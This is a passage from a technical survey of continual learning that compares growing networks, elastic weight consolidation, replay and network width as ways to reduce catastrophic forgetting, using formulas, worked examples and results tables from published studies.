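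The review *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) calls neurogenesis deep learning conceptually similar to progressive networks. Unlike progressive networks, neurogenesis deep learning later retrains its old weights, so it can forget.

The sideways connections make progressive networks expensive. Suppose every layer has n units. Between two neighbouring layers, the first column needs n² weights, the second needs 2n² and the kth needs kn². After K tasks the total is:

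n²(1 + 2 + … + K) = n²K(K + 1)/2

With 100 units per layer and ten tasks, that comes to 550,000 weights, compared with 100,000 for ten separate networks. The number of units has grown tenfold and the number of weights 55-fold.

Rusu and colleagues tried to limit the number of weights by first passing the old columns' signals through a narrower layer. They expected this to keep the number of sideways weights in each new column about equal to the number of weights in the first network. But the narrower layer needs weights from every old column, and they acknowledge in their appendix that the total number of weights grows with the square of the number of tasks.

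*LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026) still uses these columns, one for each of a robot's skills, but replaces each table of d² sideways weights with two narrow tables that hold 2rd weights in total. If d is 100 and r is 4, each link needs 800 weights instead of 10,000, though the number of links still grows with the square of the number of skills.

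Since progressive networks cannot forget, Rusu and colleagues measured whether old tasks helped with new ones. They trained networks to play video games and compared the average score during training with that of a single column trained only on the new game. The single column counts as 100% in these averages:

| Network | Variants of Pong | Atari games | 3D mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One column, trained on another game and then fully retrained | 181% | 133% | 235% |
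| Two columns, the first random and frozen | 134% | 96% | 185% |
| Two columns, the first trained on another game and frozen | 209% | 132% | 491% |

The two-column networks are the same size, so the difference between them comes from what the first column had learned. The maze average is misleading because a few very large gains raised it. The medians there were 115% with a trained first column, 108% with a random one and 112% for full retraining.

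On the Atari games, retraining one column worked as well on average as adding a second, although retraining destroyed the old skill. Networks with four columns did slightly better, at 141%. Adding columns therefore mainly helped the network keep its old skills, and the gains on new games were less consistent.

Old features sometimes hindered learning, and the worst results came from networks whose new column relied entirely on the old columns' visual features. Rusu and colleagues also found that networks used a smaller share of their features as they gained columns, which suggested that far fewer new weights would be enough.

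### Dynamically expandable networks

Yoon, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Lifelong Learning with Dynamically Expandable Networks*, tried to add only the units that each task needed. Their method trains the first task with a penalty that removes most connections, and then handles each new task in four steps:

1. **Selective retraining.** Connect the new task's output to a few units in the last hidden layer. Trace the connections of those units back to the input, and retrain only that part of the network.
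2. **Expansion.** If the error is still above a threshold, add a fixed number of units to every layer. Train them with a penalty that pushes all the incoming weights of an unhelpful unit to zero together, and then remove such units.
3. **Duplication.** Retrain with a penalty on moving away from the old weights. If a unit's incoming weights still move further than a second threshold, split it into two, so that one copy can serve the old tasks and the other the new one. Then retrain again.
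4. **Time-stamping.** Record when each unit joined the network. At test time, let each task use only the units that were present when the network learned it.

In the two-weight example, training on B moves the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 0.5), a distance of 0.5. The method would duplicate the unit with a threshold of 0.3 but not with a threshold of 0.6, even though the answer for A has halved. Distance is only a rough guide to damage, because a small change in an important weight can matter more than a large change elsewhere.

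Time stamps keep later units from interfering with earlier tasks, but they require a task label. They also don't protect the old units, which can still change within the threshold. Yoon and colleagues considered this freedom to change an advantage over progressive networks because later learning can improve performance on earlier tasks.

In their tests, the growing network performed about as well as a set of separate networks, one for each task, and used far fewer weights:

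| Data | Tasks | Share of the separate networks' weights | Equivalent number of separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits on noisy backgrounds | 10 | 18.0% | about 2 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs of 100 kinds of object | 10 | 60.3% | about 6 |
| Photographs of animals | 50 | 11.9% | about 6 |

On ten tasks with differently scrambled digits, the final network was only 1.39 times the size of the basic one. Always adding 20 units per layer produced a larger but less accurate network than choosing how many to add. Performance on old tasks declined slightly without time stamps, but Yoon and colleagues saw no noticeable decline when they used them.

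Two other groups did see forgetting. Hung, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Compacting, Picking and Growing for Unforgetting Continual Learning*, adapted Yoon and colleagues' code to a larger network and trained it on 20 tasks made from CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the first task fell gradually, with the largest drops during the last six tasks. Xu and Zhu (2018), in *Reinforced Continual Learning*, found some forgetting and attributed it to the retraining of old weights. Both groups were promoting rival methods and may have tuned Yoon and colleagues' method less well. Xu and Zhu's explanation is still plausible, because the method does not guarantee that old outputs stay the same.

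### Choosing how much to add

Xu and Zhu used a second network, called the controller, to decide how many units to add to each layer. The controller proposes a number for each layer, the main network is trained with those units added, and the controller receives a reward for high accuracy and few new units. Its proposals gradually improve over many trials for each task. The old weights stay frozen, and the main network doesn't use units added for later tasks when it performs an earlier one.

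On ten tasks from CIFAR-100, this produced a network with 42% fewer parameters than a progressive network and 53% fewer than a dynamically expandable one, and was more accurate than both. But because of all those trials, training took about 24 times as long as for the progressive network on CIFAR-100 and about 77 times as long on scrambled digits.

Hung and colleagues' method reuses capacity in the existing network before adding units. After each task, it gradually removes weights while the network still meets an accuracy goal, then freezes the rest. For the next task, it trains the freed weights and a binary mask that selects which frozen weights to use. It adds units only if the network still misses the goal on the new task. Outputs on earlier tasks stay exactly the same, provided that a task label selects the right weights and mask at test time.

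They compared this with two simpler versions, pack-and-expand and the earlier method PackNet, on 20 tasks of five classes each. Both reuse all the frozen weights, but only pack-and-expand can grow the network.

| Method | Average accuracy | Weights at the end, relative to one network |
|---|---|---|
| PackNet | 67.5% | 1 |
| Pack-and-expand | 77.1% | 2 |
| Compacting, picking and growing | 80.9% | 1.5 |
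| Twenty separate networks | 78.8% | 20 |

PackNet forgot nothing, but it had less and less room for new tasks. Growth raised accuracy by almost ten points, and selecting among the old weights added almost four more with a smaller network. Hung and colleagues thought that many frozen weights hindered new learning if every task had to use all of them. They did not test a PackNet that started with twice as many weights, so the gain from growth may come from the larger size alone. Their own method needed 2.16 times the storage of the original network, rather than 1.5 times, once they counted the masks and task-specific parts.

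### Growth without a task label

*DER* (Yan, Xie and He, 2021), short for dynamically expandable representation, addresses the harder setting in which new classes keep joining one shared output. At each step, the method freezes the existing feature extractors, which are networks without their final classifying layer, and adds a new one that starts with the previous extractor's weights. A single classifier then uses the features from all the extractors.

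Freezing the extractors preserves the old features, but the network's answers on old images can still change because the classifier's weights change and the new extractor also responds to those images. The method therefore mixes stored old images into the training, and afterwards retrains the classifier on equal numbers of images from each class.

Yan and colleagues taught a network CIFAR-100 two classes at a time, with 2,000 stored images. Its accuracy averaged 72.05% over the 50 steps, compared with 64.32% for the best competing method, which used a network of fixed size. The gap was larger after the last step, when the accuracies were 58.66% and 42.75%. Training on all the data together gave an average of 81.74%, so much of the loss from learning in steps remained.

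Fifty extractors of 11.2 million parameters each add up to 560 million. To avoid this growth, the method learns which parts of each new extractor it can remove. This cut the network's average size over the 50 steps from 285.6 million parameters to 10.15 million and lowered accuracy by less than half a point. The competing methods used 11.2 million parameters throughout. But the pruned network was larger than its average by the end, and each new extractor had to start training at full size.

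In a separate ten-step test, adding extractors raised average accuracy from 61.84% to 73.26%. The unpruned network in this test had, on average, more than five times as many parameters as a single extractor, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from freezing and adding units and how much from the network's larger size.

*Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition* (2024) points to two practical drawbacks of the method, which has to store real images and run every extractor for every prediction. The method in *A Model or 603 Exemplars* (2022) needs fewer resources because it shares the early layers and adds only new deep layers, and it can use the memory this saves to store more images.

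### Elastic weight consolidation

The chief rival to growth in these years kept the network the same size. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights in proportion to their importance for old tasks. After learning task A, the network trains on task B by minimising:

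L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_B is the error on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its value after task A. The number λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Fᵢ is the weight's importance, taken from the Fisher information, which measures how much the network's output probabilities change when the weight changes slightly. The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value, and it pulls harder on the more important weights. Training on B requires no examples from task A.

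Both weights in the two-weight example are equally important for A = (1, 1), so each has F = 1. Take half the squared difference between output and answer as the error, and set λ to 1. Training on B then minimises:

½w₁² + ½(w₁ − 0.5)² + ½(w₂ − 0.5)²

The minimum is at (0.25, 0.5), which gives 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. Both answers are wrong, but the weights (0, 1) would make both right. For A only the sum of the weights matters, so raising the second weight could make up for lowering the first. The method can't find this solution because it treats each weight separately. The full Fisher information also captures how weights compensate for one another, but it has one entry for every pair of weights, which is far too many for a large network.

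Kirkpatrick and colleagues' network learned a long series of scrambled-digit tasks with only a modest rise in errors. A penalty that protected all weights equally did worse, preserving some of the first task but leaving the network unable to learn the second properly.

They also trained a system on sets of ten Atari games, returning to each game several times. Each game counted for at most 1 point, which meant human-level play, so the highest possible total was 10. Ordinary training never got the total above 1. With the penalty, the system learned several games but did worse than ten separate networks. It also had other aids, including a separate short-term replay memory and a few separate parameters for each game. The system inferred which game it was playing, and giving it the correct label improved the score only modestly.

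Kirkpatrick and colleagues suspected that inaccurate estimates of importance partly caused the shortfall. They added noise to the weights only in directions that the estimates implied would have no effect. Performance still fell, so some weights that appeared unimportant evidently did matter.

Studies also compute the estimates in different ways. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) notes that the original paper did not explain how to compute them, and that the most common way relies on crude approximations. Two studies of elastic weight consolidation may therefore have tested somewhat different methods.

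A network of fixed size also has less freedom to learn as protected tasks accumulate. *SLE-FNO* (2026) warns that strong penalties can make later tasks slower or harder to learn, and that keeping separate importance values for every task takes extra storage. In *NORACL*, Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues (2026) analysed a simple problem in which a network learns one random pattern after another. With elastic weight consolidation, the proportion of new information that the network takes in falls as 1/t, where t is the number of tasks so far, reaching about a tenth by the tenth task.

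Networks that grow avoid this limit by adding weights that no old task depends on. In Xu and Zhu's experiments, they were much more accurate than networks trained with elastic weight consolidation, but they also ended with more parameters, so the comparison does not show whether growth itself was responsible for the higher accuracy.

### What the methods freeze, need and cost

| Method | Old weights | Needed at test time | Growth |
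|---|---|---|---|
| Net2Net | All keep training | Nothing extra | Set by the user |
| Progressive networks | Frozen | Task label | One column per task; weights grow with the square of the number of tasks |
| Dynamically expandable networks | Partly retrained | Task label | New units when the error stays high, and copies of units that drift |
| Reinforced continual learning | Frozen | Task label | Set by the controller for each task |
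| Compacting, picking and growing | Frozen after pruning | Task label and masks | Only when the freed weights are not enough |
| Dynamically expandable representation | Frozen, except in the classifier | All extractors, but no label | One pruned extractor per step |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Trainable, but penalised for changing | No label, unless tasks have separate outputs | None |

The three methods that preserve old answers exactly all require a task label, so that the network can leave out units added later and repeat its original calculation. As a result, old tasks can't benefit from anything the network learns later. Without a label, old and new units contribute to the same answer, and Yan and colleagues needed stored images to keep the two in balance.

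*An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) lists steady growth in size and choosing the right network at test time as the two main problems for methods that add a network per task. A system could guess the task from its input, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues' game player did, but a wrong guess would send the input to the wrong units. The answer could then be wrong even though the old skill was intact.

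## New units or just a larger network? Controlled comparisons, 2018 to 2026

A growing network can beat a fixed one simply because it ends up larger, keeps old examples or receives a task label. In 2016, Draelos and colleagues controlled for final size by comparing networks that ended equally large, but found only a small advantage for growth. Parisi, Ji and Wermter found a much larger advantage in a different kind of network in *On the role of neurogenesis in overcoming catastrophic forgetting* (2018).

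### The Grow-When-Required rule

Each unit in a Grow-When-Required network stores a prototype, which is a list of numbers as long as the input. The network finds the prototype nearest to the input and computes its own activity:

a = exp(−d)

Here d is the squared distance between the input and that prototype, so a perfect match gives an activity of 1. Each unit also has a habituation counter, h, which starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the unit responds to more inputs.

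The network adds a unit if its activity is below one threshold and the nearest unit's counter is below another. The second condition gives existing units a chance to learn first. The new prototype lies halfway between the input and the nearest old one. If the network doesn't need a new unit, it moves the nearest prototype towards the input:

change = ε × h × (input − prototype)

The learning rate ε is small, and h makes well-used prototypes move even less. Units linked to the nearest one also move slightly.

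Suppose the nearest prototype is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 0). The squared distance is 1, so the activity is 0.37. If the threshold is 0.5 and the old unit is well used, the network adds a unit at (0.5, 0), whose activity for this input is 0.78. Moving the old prototype that far would take seven updates if ε × h stayed at 0.1, and would pull it away from the inputs it used to match.

The network classifies an input by finding the unit nearest to it and choosing the label that has occurred most often among inputs nearest to that unit. The version that Parisi and colleagues tested also uses the preceding inputs, which helps with video.

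### Equal size, unequal learning speed

Parisi and colleagues tested the rule on CORe50, a collection of videos of 50 objects in ten categories. The network had to identify the individual object. Categories arrived one after another, and the network trained on each example once. The growing network started with two units and could have at most 2,500. The fixed network had 2,500 from the start, with random prototypes. After ten categories, accuracy averaged over ten runs was 83.24% for the growing network and 32.41% for the fixed one.

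A larger final size cannot explain this gap, but slow learning may explain part of it. When the researchers shuffled all the data together, which removed sequential forgetting, the fixed network needed 33 passes to become competitive and the growing one needed 16. With only one pass over each category, the fixed network may never have learned many of the objects properly. Parisi and colleagues wrote that one pass was not enough for it. Overall accuracy does not separate objects the network forgot from objects it never learned.

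The random starting prototypes may have made this worse. A prototype that starts far from every input may never be the nearest, so its unit may learn little or nothing. The fixed network could then have had fewer than 2,500 useful units. Starting its prototypes near real inputs, or training it for more passes per category, would have made the comparison fairer.

Replay did not significantly improve the fixed network. The method replays chains of prototypes that tend to become active one after another, and the fixed network's prototypes represented the images poorly. In the group's earlier experiments, replay had raised a growing network's accuracy on a sequence of new classes from 73.02% to 86.14%.

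Only the prototypes could grow or change in these experiments. A frozen image classifier, trained beforehand on a large set of photographs, turned each video frame into 256 numbers. The result is good evidence for adding prototypes on top of stable features, but not much evidence about adding units to deep layers that train by gradient descent. In those layers, the advantage over a size-matched control can be much smaller. The growing network of Raghunathan and colleagues only slightly outperformed its control on a test with photographs.

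### Width without growth

If size alone reduces forgetting, a network that starts wide should forget less even if it never grows. Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2022) tested this with ordinary sequential training in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*. One network learned handwritten digits rotated to five angles, and another learned 20 five-class tasks from CIFAR-100.

| Test | Width of layers | Accuracy right after each task | Average drop from peak | Final average accuracy |
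|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 32 units | 95.5% | 36.9 points | 65.9% |
| Rotated digits | 2,048 units | 96.6% | 26.7 points | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 81.1% | 37.3 points | 47.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Eight times standard | 87.5% | 29.4 points | 59.7% |

The wider networks also learned new tasks slightly better, so reduced learning does not explain why they forgot less. Adding more layers did not help and sometimes made forgetting worse. Still, a 64-fold increase in width reduced forgetting by only about ten points on the rotated digits, and most of it remained.

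Mirzadeh and colleagues argued that capacity alone could not explain the effect, because two networks that can represent the same functions may forget differently. For example, a linear unit with weights (1, 0) correctly outputs 1 for input A = (1, 0) but outputs 0 for input B = (0, 1), when it should also output 1. Training on B changes the weights to (1, 1) and leaves the output for A at 1.

If we put a linear hidden unit with the same weights in front of an output weight of 1, the network still computes only linear functions, but both inputs share the output weight. Training on B in small steps raises this weight to about 1.27 and the hidden unit's second weight from 0 to about 0.79. The answer for B is then 1.27 × 0.79 = 1, the correct value, but the answer for A has risen to 1.27.

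The damage done by a small training step depends on the angle between the gradients of the two tasks. To a first approximation:

change in old error = −η × (old gradient · new gradient)

Here η is the learning rate, and the dot means multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the results. If the gradients are at right angles, the sum is 0 and the step leaves the old error almost unchanged. In the experiments, gradients for different tasks came closer to right angles as the networks got wider. The weights of very wide networks also tend to stay near their starting values during training, so old answers change less.

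This benefit shrinks as networks get wider. In *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning*, Guha and Lakshman (2024) proved an upper limit on the average change in a network's outputs for an old task. With everything else fixed, the limit is proportional to W^−β, where W is the width and β depends on the data. They estimated β at 0.311 for rotated digits and 0.12 for rotated images of clothing, so halving the limit would require a network about nine times as wide for the digits and more than 300 times as wide for the clothing.

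Guha and Lakshman's proof assumes that the weights move less in wider networks, at a rate set by β, which they took from experiments rather than derived. It also gives each task its own input and output layers, so the network needs a task label. But their tests with layers of up to 65,536 units showed the diminishing returns that the formula predicts.

How long the network trains may matter as much as its width. Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2026), in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, analysed networks with one hidden layer on artificial tasks whose clusters of data lie at right angles to one another. One term in their upper limit on forgetting is proportional to:

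η²T²K² / √m

T is the number of training steps per task, K is the number of later tasks, and m is the number of hidden units. Doubling the training steps makes this term four times as large, and offsetting that increase takes 16 times as many hidden units. Other terms do not depend on width, so width is not enough by itself, even in this favourable setting. One of those terms shrinks as the number of training examples per task grows.

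The same paper describes a dispute about whether width still helps after longer training. Wenger and colleagues (2023) claimed that the benefit disappears if training continues until the network stops improving. Graldi and colleagues (2024) replied that width helps only when training stops early enough to keep the weights near their starting values. The results of Taheri and colleagues support a benefit when training stops that early. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained for only five passes per task, so their figures may overstate how much width helps a fully trained network.

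### Capacity and training in language models

A network can also forget because it is full. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) separated this cause from the effects of training. The researchers compared a language model trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter with one trained on 17,000. They then trained both on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on text the models had generated beforehand.

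The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained model got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish, however strong the penalty. It had only six million parameters. Language models can typically store two to four bits per parameter, which would give this one a capacity of roughly 1.5 to 3 megabytes. Training on 100 billion tokens had probably used up most of that capacity.

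Other models forgot even though they had enough capacity. A model with two million parameters was trained in turn on addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and a second kind of addition. With ordinary training, it lost each old skill. When the same model generated problems from the earlier tasks and replayed them during training, it kept all four skills, so a lack of capacity had not caused the forgetting.

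Larger models forgot less than smaller ones that initially predicted text equally well. Replay made a bigger difference than size. A low learning rate also reduced forgetting, but the model then needed many more training steps to learn the new material. With replay, Marek and colleagues could use a high learning rate and still avoid most of the forgetting.

Adding weights and freezing the old ones did not ensure retention. LoRA freezes a model's original weights and trains small added matrices of weights. Models trained this way learned less mathematics and forgot more of the earlier material than models given ordinary further training. The added weights can make old answers worse, as a badly chosen new unit can.

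If these findings apply to growth, the added capacity should matter most in a model that has little capacity left. Marek and colleagues did not test growth. Most of their models had at most 46 million parameters and learned only one new task, but they also found that replay prevented almost all forgetting in a model with a billion parameters that learned to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware.

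### Storing networks or storing images

Yan and colleagues' dynamically expandable representation, known as DER, beat fixed-size networks that stored the same number of old images, but a fixed network could use the memory taken up by DER's extra feature extractors to store more images. *A Model or 603 Exemplars* takes its title from this exchange. The standard network for CIFAR-100 has 463,504 parameters of four bytes each, and an image takes 3,072 bytes:

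463,504 × 4 / 3,072 ≈ 603

One extra extractor uses as much memory as 603 images. When iCaRL, an established replay method, used this extra memory to store images, its average accuracy rose from 62% to 70%.

With equal memory, growing the network was no longer clearly better. After ten steps of ten classes each, the growing method, DER, reached 60.26% accuracy, against 59.26% for the best fixed network. After 20 steps of five classes each, DER reached 57.34% and the best fixed network 61.00%. DER had stored 20 extractors by then, so the fixed networks could keep 13,466 images in the same memory, compared with DER's 2,000.

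Memory budgets also affect how good each extractor can be. At the smallest budget, 7.6 megabytes, DER's ten extractors fit only if each one was very small, and DER did worse than the replay methods. It became competitive at 12.4 megabytes, where each extractor could have more layers.

In *Grow, Assess, Compress*, Garcia-Castañeda, Irureta and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison that included ImageNet-100, a collection of larger photographs. The figures below show accuracy after the last step. The fixed network uses plain replay.

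| Data | Growing network (DER), 2,000 images | Fixed network, 2,000 images | Fixed network, equal memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 20 steps | 56.89% | 37.25% | 60.83% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 steps | 60.47% | 40.05% | 56.37% |
| ImageNet-100, 20 steps | 64.62% | 36.34% | 54.96% |
| ImageNet-100, 10 steps | 67.00% | 42.64% | 53.58% |

On CIFAR-100 with 20 steps, growth led by almost 20 points before memory was equalized and trailed by about four afterward. In the other three tests, growth stayed ahead, but by much less. Image size probably explains much of the difference between the data sets. With 20 steps, the fixed network could store about 27% of the training images in CIFAR-100, but only about 6% of those in ImageNet-100.

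In a separate ten-step test on CIFAR-100, *Forget Forgetting* (2025) found that a fixed-size method began to match growing ones once it could store more than 40% of the training data. Stored images can therefore replace new units, but it may take a very large number of images.

At equal memory, a method by Garcia-Castañeda and colleagues had the highest final accuracy in all four tests, including 65.17% on CIFAR-100 and 68.84% on ImageNet-100 after 20 steps. It merges a new extractor with an old one when the old one has spare capacity, and otherwise keeps both. It uses the memory this saves to store more images.

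### The value of knowing the task

Van de Ven and colleagues showed in tests on digits that a task label can improve retention without any new units. A progressive network needs this label, so comparing it with a method that gets no label partly measures the label's benefit.

Cheng (2026), in *Context Channel Capacity*, made a much stronger claim, that any method without information about the current task must forget. Cheng calls such information a context signal. It could be a task label or something the network works out from its inputs. The context channel capacity, C, is the largest amount of information, in bits, that this signal can pass on to the weights the network uses for its answer. Cheng's formula for the least possible forgetting is:

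forgetting ≥ (1 − C / log₂K) × maximum forgetting

K is the number of equally likely tasks, and the limit is 0 if the formula gives a negative number. Telling five tasks apart takes log₂5 bits, or about 2.32. A network with no context signal has C = 0, so according to the formula it must forget as much as a network that retains only its latest task.

The experiments used the same five pairs of digits as van de Ven and colleagues' tests. The method that used a context signal was a hypernetwork, a network that produces another network's weights, here from the task label.

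| Method | Context signal | Training | Final accuracy | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | One task after another | 18.7% | 97.1% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | None | One task after another | 18.9% | 97.6% |
| Learning without forgetting | None | One task after another | 24.2% | 54.8% |
| Replay of 200 images per task | None | One task after another, plus old images | 85.9% | 12.5% |
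| Hypernetwork | Task label | All tasks together | 98.8% | 0.0% |

These results contradict the formula. The replay network had no context signal, so the formula predicts forgetting of about 97%, but it forgot only 12.5%. Cheng notes that replay breaks the usual rule against revisiting old data, but the theorem does not exclude replay. The same paper describes a brain-inspired network with no context signal that forgot essentially nothing, though its accuracy was only 73.2%.

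The proof wrongly assumes that a network will answer at chance level if its weights do not identify the current task. One set of weights can serve several tasks, as joint training on all ten digits shows. The proof also contains an algebra error. An earlier line puts the minimum at (log₂K − C − 1) / log₂(K − 1) of the maximum, which is about 66% for five tasks and no context, but the final formula drops the −1 without justification, which raises the minimum to 100%. Replay's 12.5% is far below both figures.

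The experiments also don't show that the context signal prevented forgetting in the hypernetwork. The hypernetwork trained on all five tasks together, so it never had to stay accurate on an old task while learning a new one. Cheng acknowledges that this avoids sequential forgetting "by construction". A fair test would train the hypernetwork on one task after another, or train the other networks on all the tasks together.

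Cheng's test for whether a network uses its context signal is more useful. It gives the network the signal for the wrong task and measures how much accuracy falls. The hypernetwork's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 1.2%, so it clearly depended on the signal. Another method that received a context signal was just as accurate with the wrong one, so it evidently did not use it. The same test would show how much a growing network relies on its task label.

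One version of the hypernetwork identified the task without a task label, using the average and spread of pixel values across a group of images from the same task. This worked as well as the task label on digits, but on five tasks made from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, its accuracy was 54.4%, compared with 77.7% with the task label. A signal based on gradients raised accuracy to 77.0%, but computing it requires some correctly labelled examples from the task at test time.

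A network needs a context signal when the same input has different correct answers in different tasks. Suppose one task is to decide whether a digit is odd, another is to decide whether it is greater than five, and both use the same yes-or-no output. For a 3, the correct answer is yes in the first task and no in the second. A network that receives only the image must get one of them wrong, however many units it adds.

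## Which layers forget, 2014 to 2026

Draelos and colleagues expected the deepest layers to need new units most often, because the features there are too specialised for new classes. This does not show that networks also forget old classes in their deep layers, so researchers had to test that separately.

### General and specialised features

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured how specialised each layer of an image classifier is. They randomly split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first few layers of one network into a new network, froze them and trained the remaining layers on the other half of the classes.

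The first two layers that Yosinski and colleagues copied worked almost perfectly for the other half's classes. Accuracy dropped slightly with three copied layers and more with four to seven. Specialised features caused only part of this drop. As a control, they copied layers into a network that learned the same half again, and accuracy still fell if the cut came in the middle. Neighbouring layers had adapted to each other, and retraining the layers after the cut did not restore that fit. Losing this fit explained most of the drop with three to five copied layers, while specialisation explained most of it with six or seven.

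Specialisation mattered more when the tasks differed more. With seven copied layers, accuracy dropped by about 8% when the classes were split at random, but by 25% when they were split into man-made and natural things. Deep layers trained on one set of classes are therefore poor at representing very different classes. But the copied layers were frozen, so the experiment could not show which layers would forget if training continued.

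### Three tests for where forgetting happens

*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) examines where in a network forgetting occurs. In one test, a network learned five classes of CIFAR-10 and then the other five, with a separate output layer for each task. In the other, it sorted CIFAR-100 images into broad categories whose examples changed between tasks. For example, it might learn "aquatic mammal" from dolphins and "vehicle" from bicycles, then train on whales and motorcycles. The output layer stayed the same, and the network received no task label. The tests used VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks, the last two of which have connections that skip layers.

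They first compared each layer's representations of the same images before and after the second task, using a similarity score called centred kernel alignment:

similarity = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are the layer's activations before and after, with one row per image, one column per unit, and each column's average subtracted. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 for identical representations and close to 0 for unrelated ones. (The paper's printed formula also squares the two terms in the denominator, which would not give 1 for identical representations.) Scores stayed high in the early layers and fell sharply in the later ones.

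A changed representation does not necessarily cause wrong answers, so Ramasesh and colleagues also intervened in the networks. Freezing the lowest layers during the second task barely affected accuracy on that task, so the networks could learn it with little change to those layers. The researchers also trained all the layers on the second task, then reset blocks of them to their weights from before that task. Resetting the highest layers restored much of the lost accuracy on the first task, while resetting the same number of the lowest layers restored much less. This is the most direct evidence that changes in deep layers cause forgetting.

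Giving each task its own copy of the two deepest blocks of layers also recovered a significant part of the lost accuracy in all three types of network. This resembles growth, but it adds whole blocks and needs a task label. Widening the entire network to roughly ten times as many parameters barely changed the percentage of accuracy lost. Training here lasted about 30 passes per task, much longer than in the later study by Mirzadeh and colleagues, which found a clearer benefit from width.

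Replay and elastic weight consolidation both reduced forgetting by stabilizing the deeper layers. As Ramasesh and colleagues replayed more old examples or strengthened the penalty on changing weights, the representations changed less, especially in those layers.

The networks also forgot less if the new output layer was trained alone for a few passes before the other layers were trained with it. The random weights of a new output layer apparently cause some of the forgetting, because the rest of the network adapts to them.

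### A model with fixed features

Since the early layers changed so little, Ramasesh and colleagues analysed a simple model in which all features stay fixed after the first task and only the last layer learns. The output for input x is:

f(x) = Σᵢ θᵢgᵢ(x)

Here gᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i, and θᵢ is its outgoing weight. One step of gradient descent on the new inputs x′ changes each weight by:

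Δθᵢ = −η Σ L′(x′) gᵢ(x′)

The sum runs over all the new inputs, and η is the learning rate. L′(x′) is the rate at which the error on x′ changes with the output. If the error is half the squared difference, L′ is simply the output minus the correct answer. Multiplying each weight change by the old input's feature and adding up the results gives the change in the old answer:

Δf(x) = −η Σ Θ(x, x′) L′(x′)

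Θ(x, x′) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) gᵢ(x′)

Θ is the overlap between the features of the old input and those of a new one. A sum of products of two lists can never exceed the product of the lists' lengths, so:

|Δf(x)| ≤ η ‖Θ(x)‖ ‖L′‖

Θ(x) lists the old input's overlaps with all the new inputs, and L′ lists the corresponding rates. If every overlap is zero, the old answer cannot change. The formula thus expresses French's account of forgetting as overlap. Ramasesh and colleagues confirmed this by rotating the second task's features until they were at right angles to the first task's. The last layer's weights changed a great deal, but the network forgot nothing. Keeping the weights steady is therefore not the only way to prevent forgetting.

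Two features are enough to show how similarity matters. Suppose the weights are (1, 0) and old input A has features (1, 0), so its answer is 1, which is correct. The correct answer for a new input B is also 1. With a learning rate of 1 and the half-squared error, one step corrects B exactly in each of these cases:

| Features of B | Overlap with A | Answer for B before training | Answer for A after training |
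|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Learning B changes the answer for A only when the two partly overlap. With full overlap, the network already answers B correctly and has nothing to learn. With no overlap, it learns B by changing a weight that does not affect the answer for A. If the overlap is c, the answer for A changes by c(1 − c), which is largest when c is 0.5.

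This pattern depends on similar inputs having similar answers. If B had the features (1, 0) but its correct answer were 0, the same step would change the answer for A from 1 to 0, so full overlap would do the most damage.

### Similarity depends on what the network has learned

At first, experiments with real images seemed to give conflicting results about how task similarity affects forgetting. A network that had learned to tell two animals apart forgot less when the second task also used animals than when it used objects such as ships and trucks. But when the first task included two animals and two objects, a second task with animals made the network forget the original animals more than the original objects.

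Ramasesh and colleagues explained this by what the first task had taught the network. Training only on animals doesn't teach a network to represent objects differently, so its representations of the two overlap even though they need different answers. Training on both teaches the network to separate them, and learning about new animals then disturbs what it knows about objects less. To test the whole range of similarity between tasks, they trained networks on blends of old and new images, with the labels blended too. Forgetting was worst at intermediate blends.

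Earlier studies had found the same pattern, according to *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021). Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, showed that it also depends on spare capacity. In their linear model, the second task uses the first task's inputs after a random rotation of some of their dimensions. If α is the share of dimensions rotated, worst-case forgetting on a standard scale is:

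- α²(1 − α)² when the model has far more weights than the data needs
- 2α when it has only just enough

The first expression peaks at α = 0.5, but the second keeps rising as the tasks become less alike. A nearly full model therefore forgets most when the new task is completely different. For such a task, doubling the number of weights from the bare minimum lowers the limit from 2 to about 0.88, and using ten times the minimum lowers it to about 0.12. But at α = 0.5, the limit stays above zero no matter how many weights the model has. These figures compare models that had their full size from the start, but they suggest that adding capacity would help most when a nearly full network faces an unfamiliar task.

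### When early layers change most

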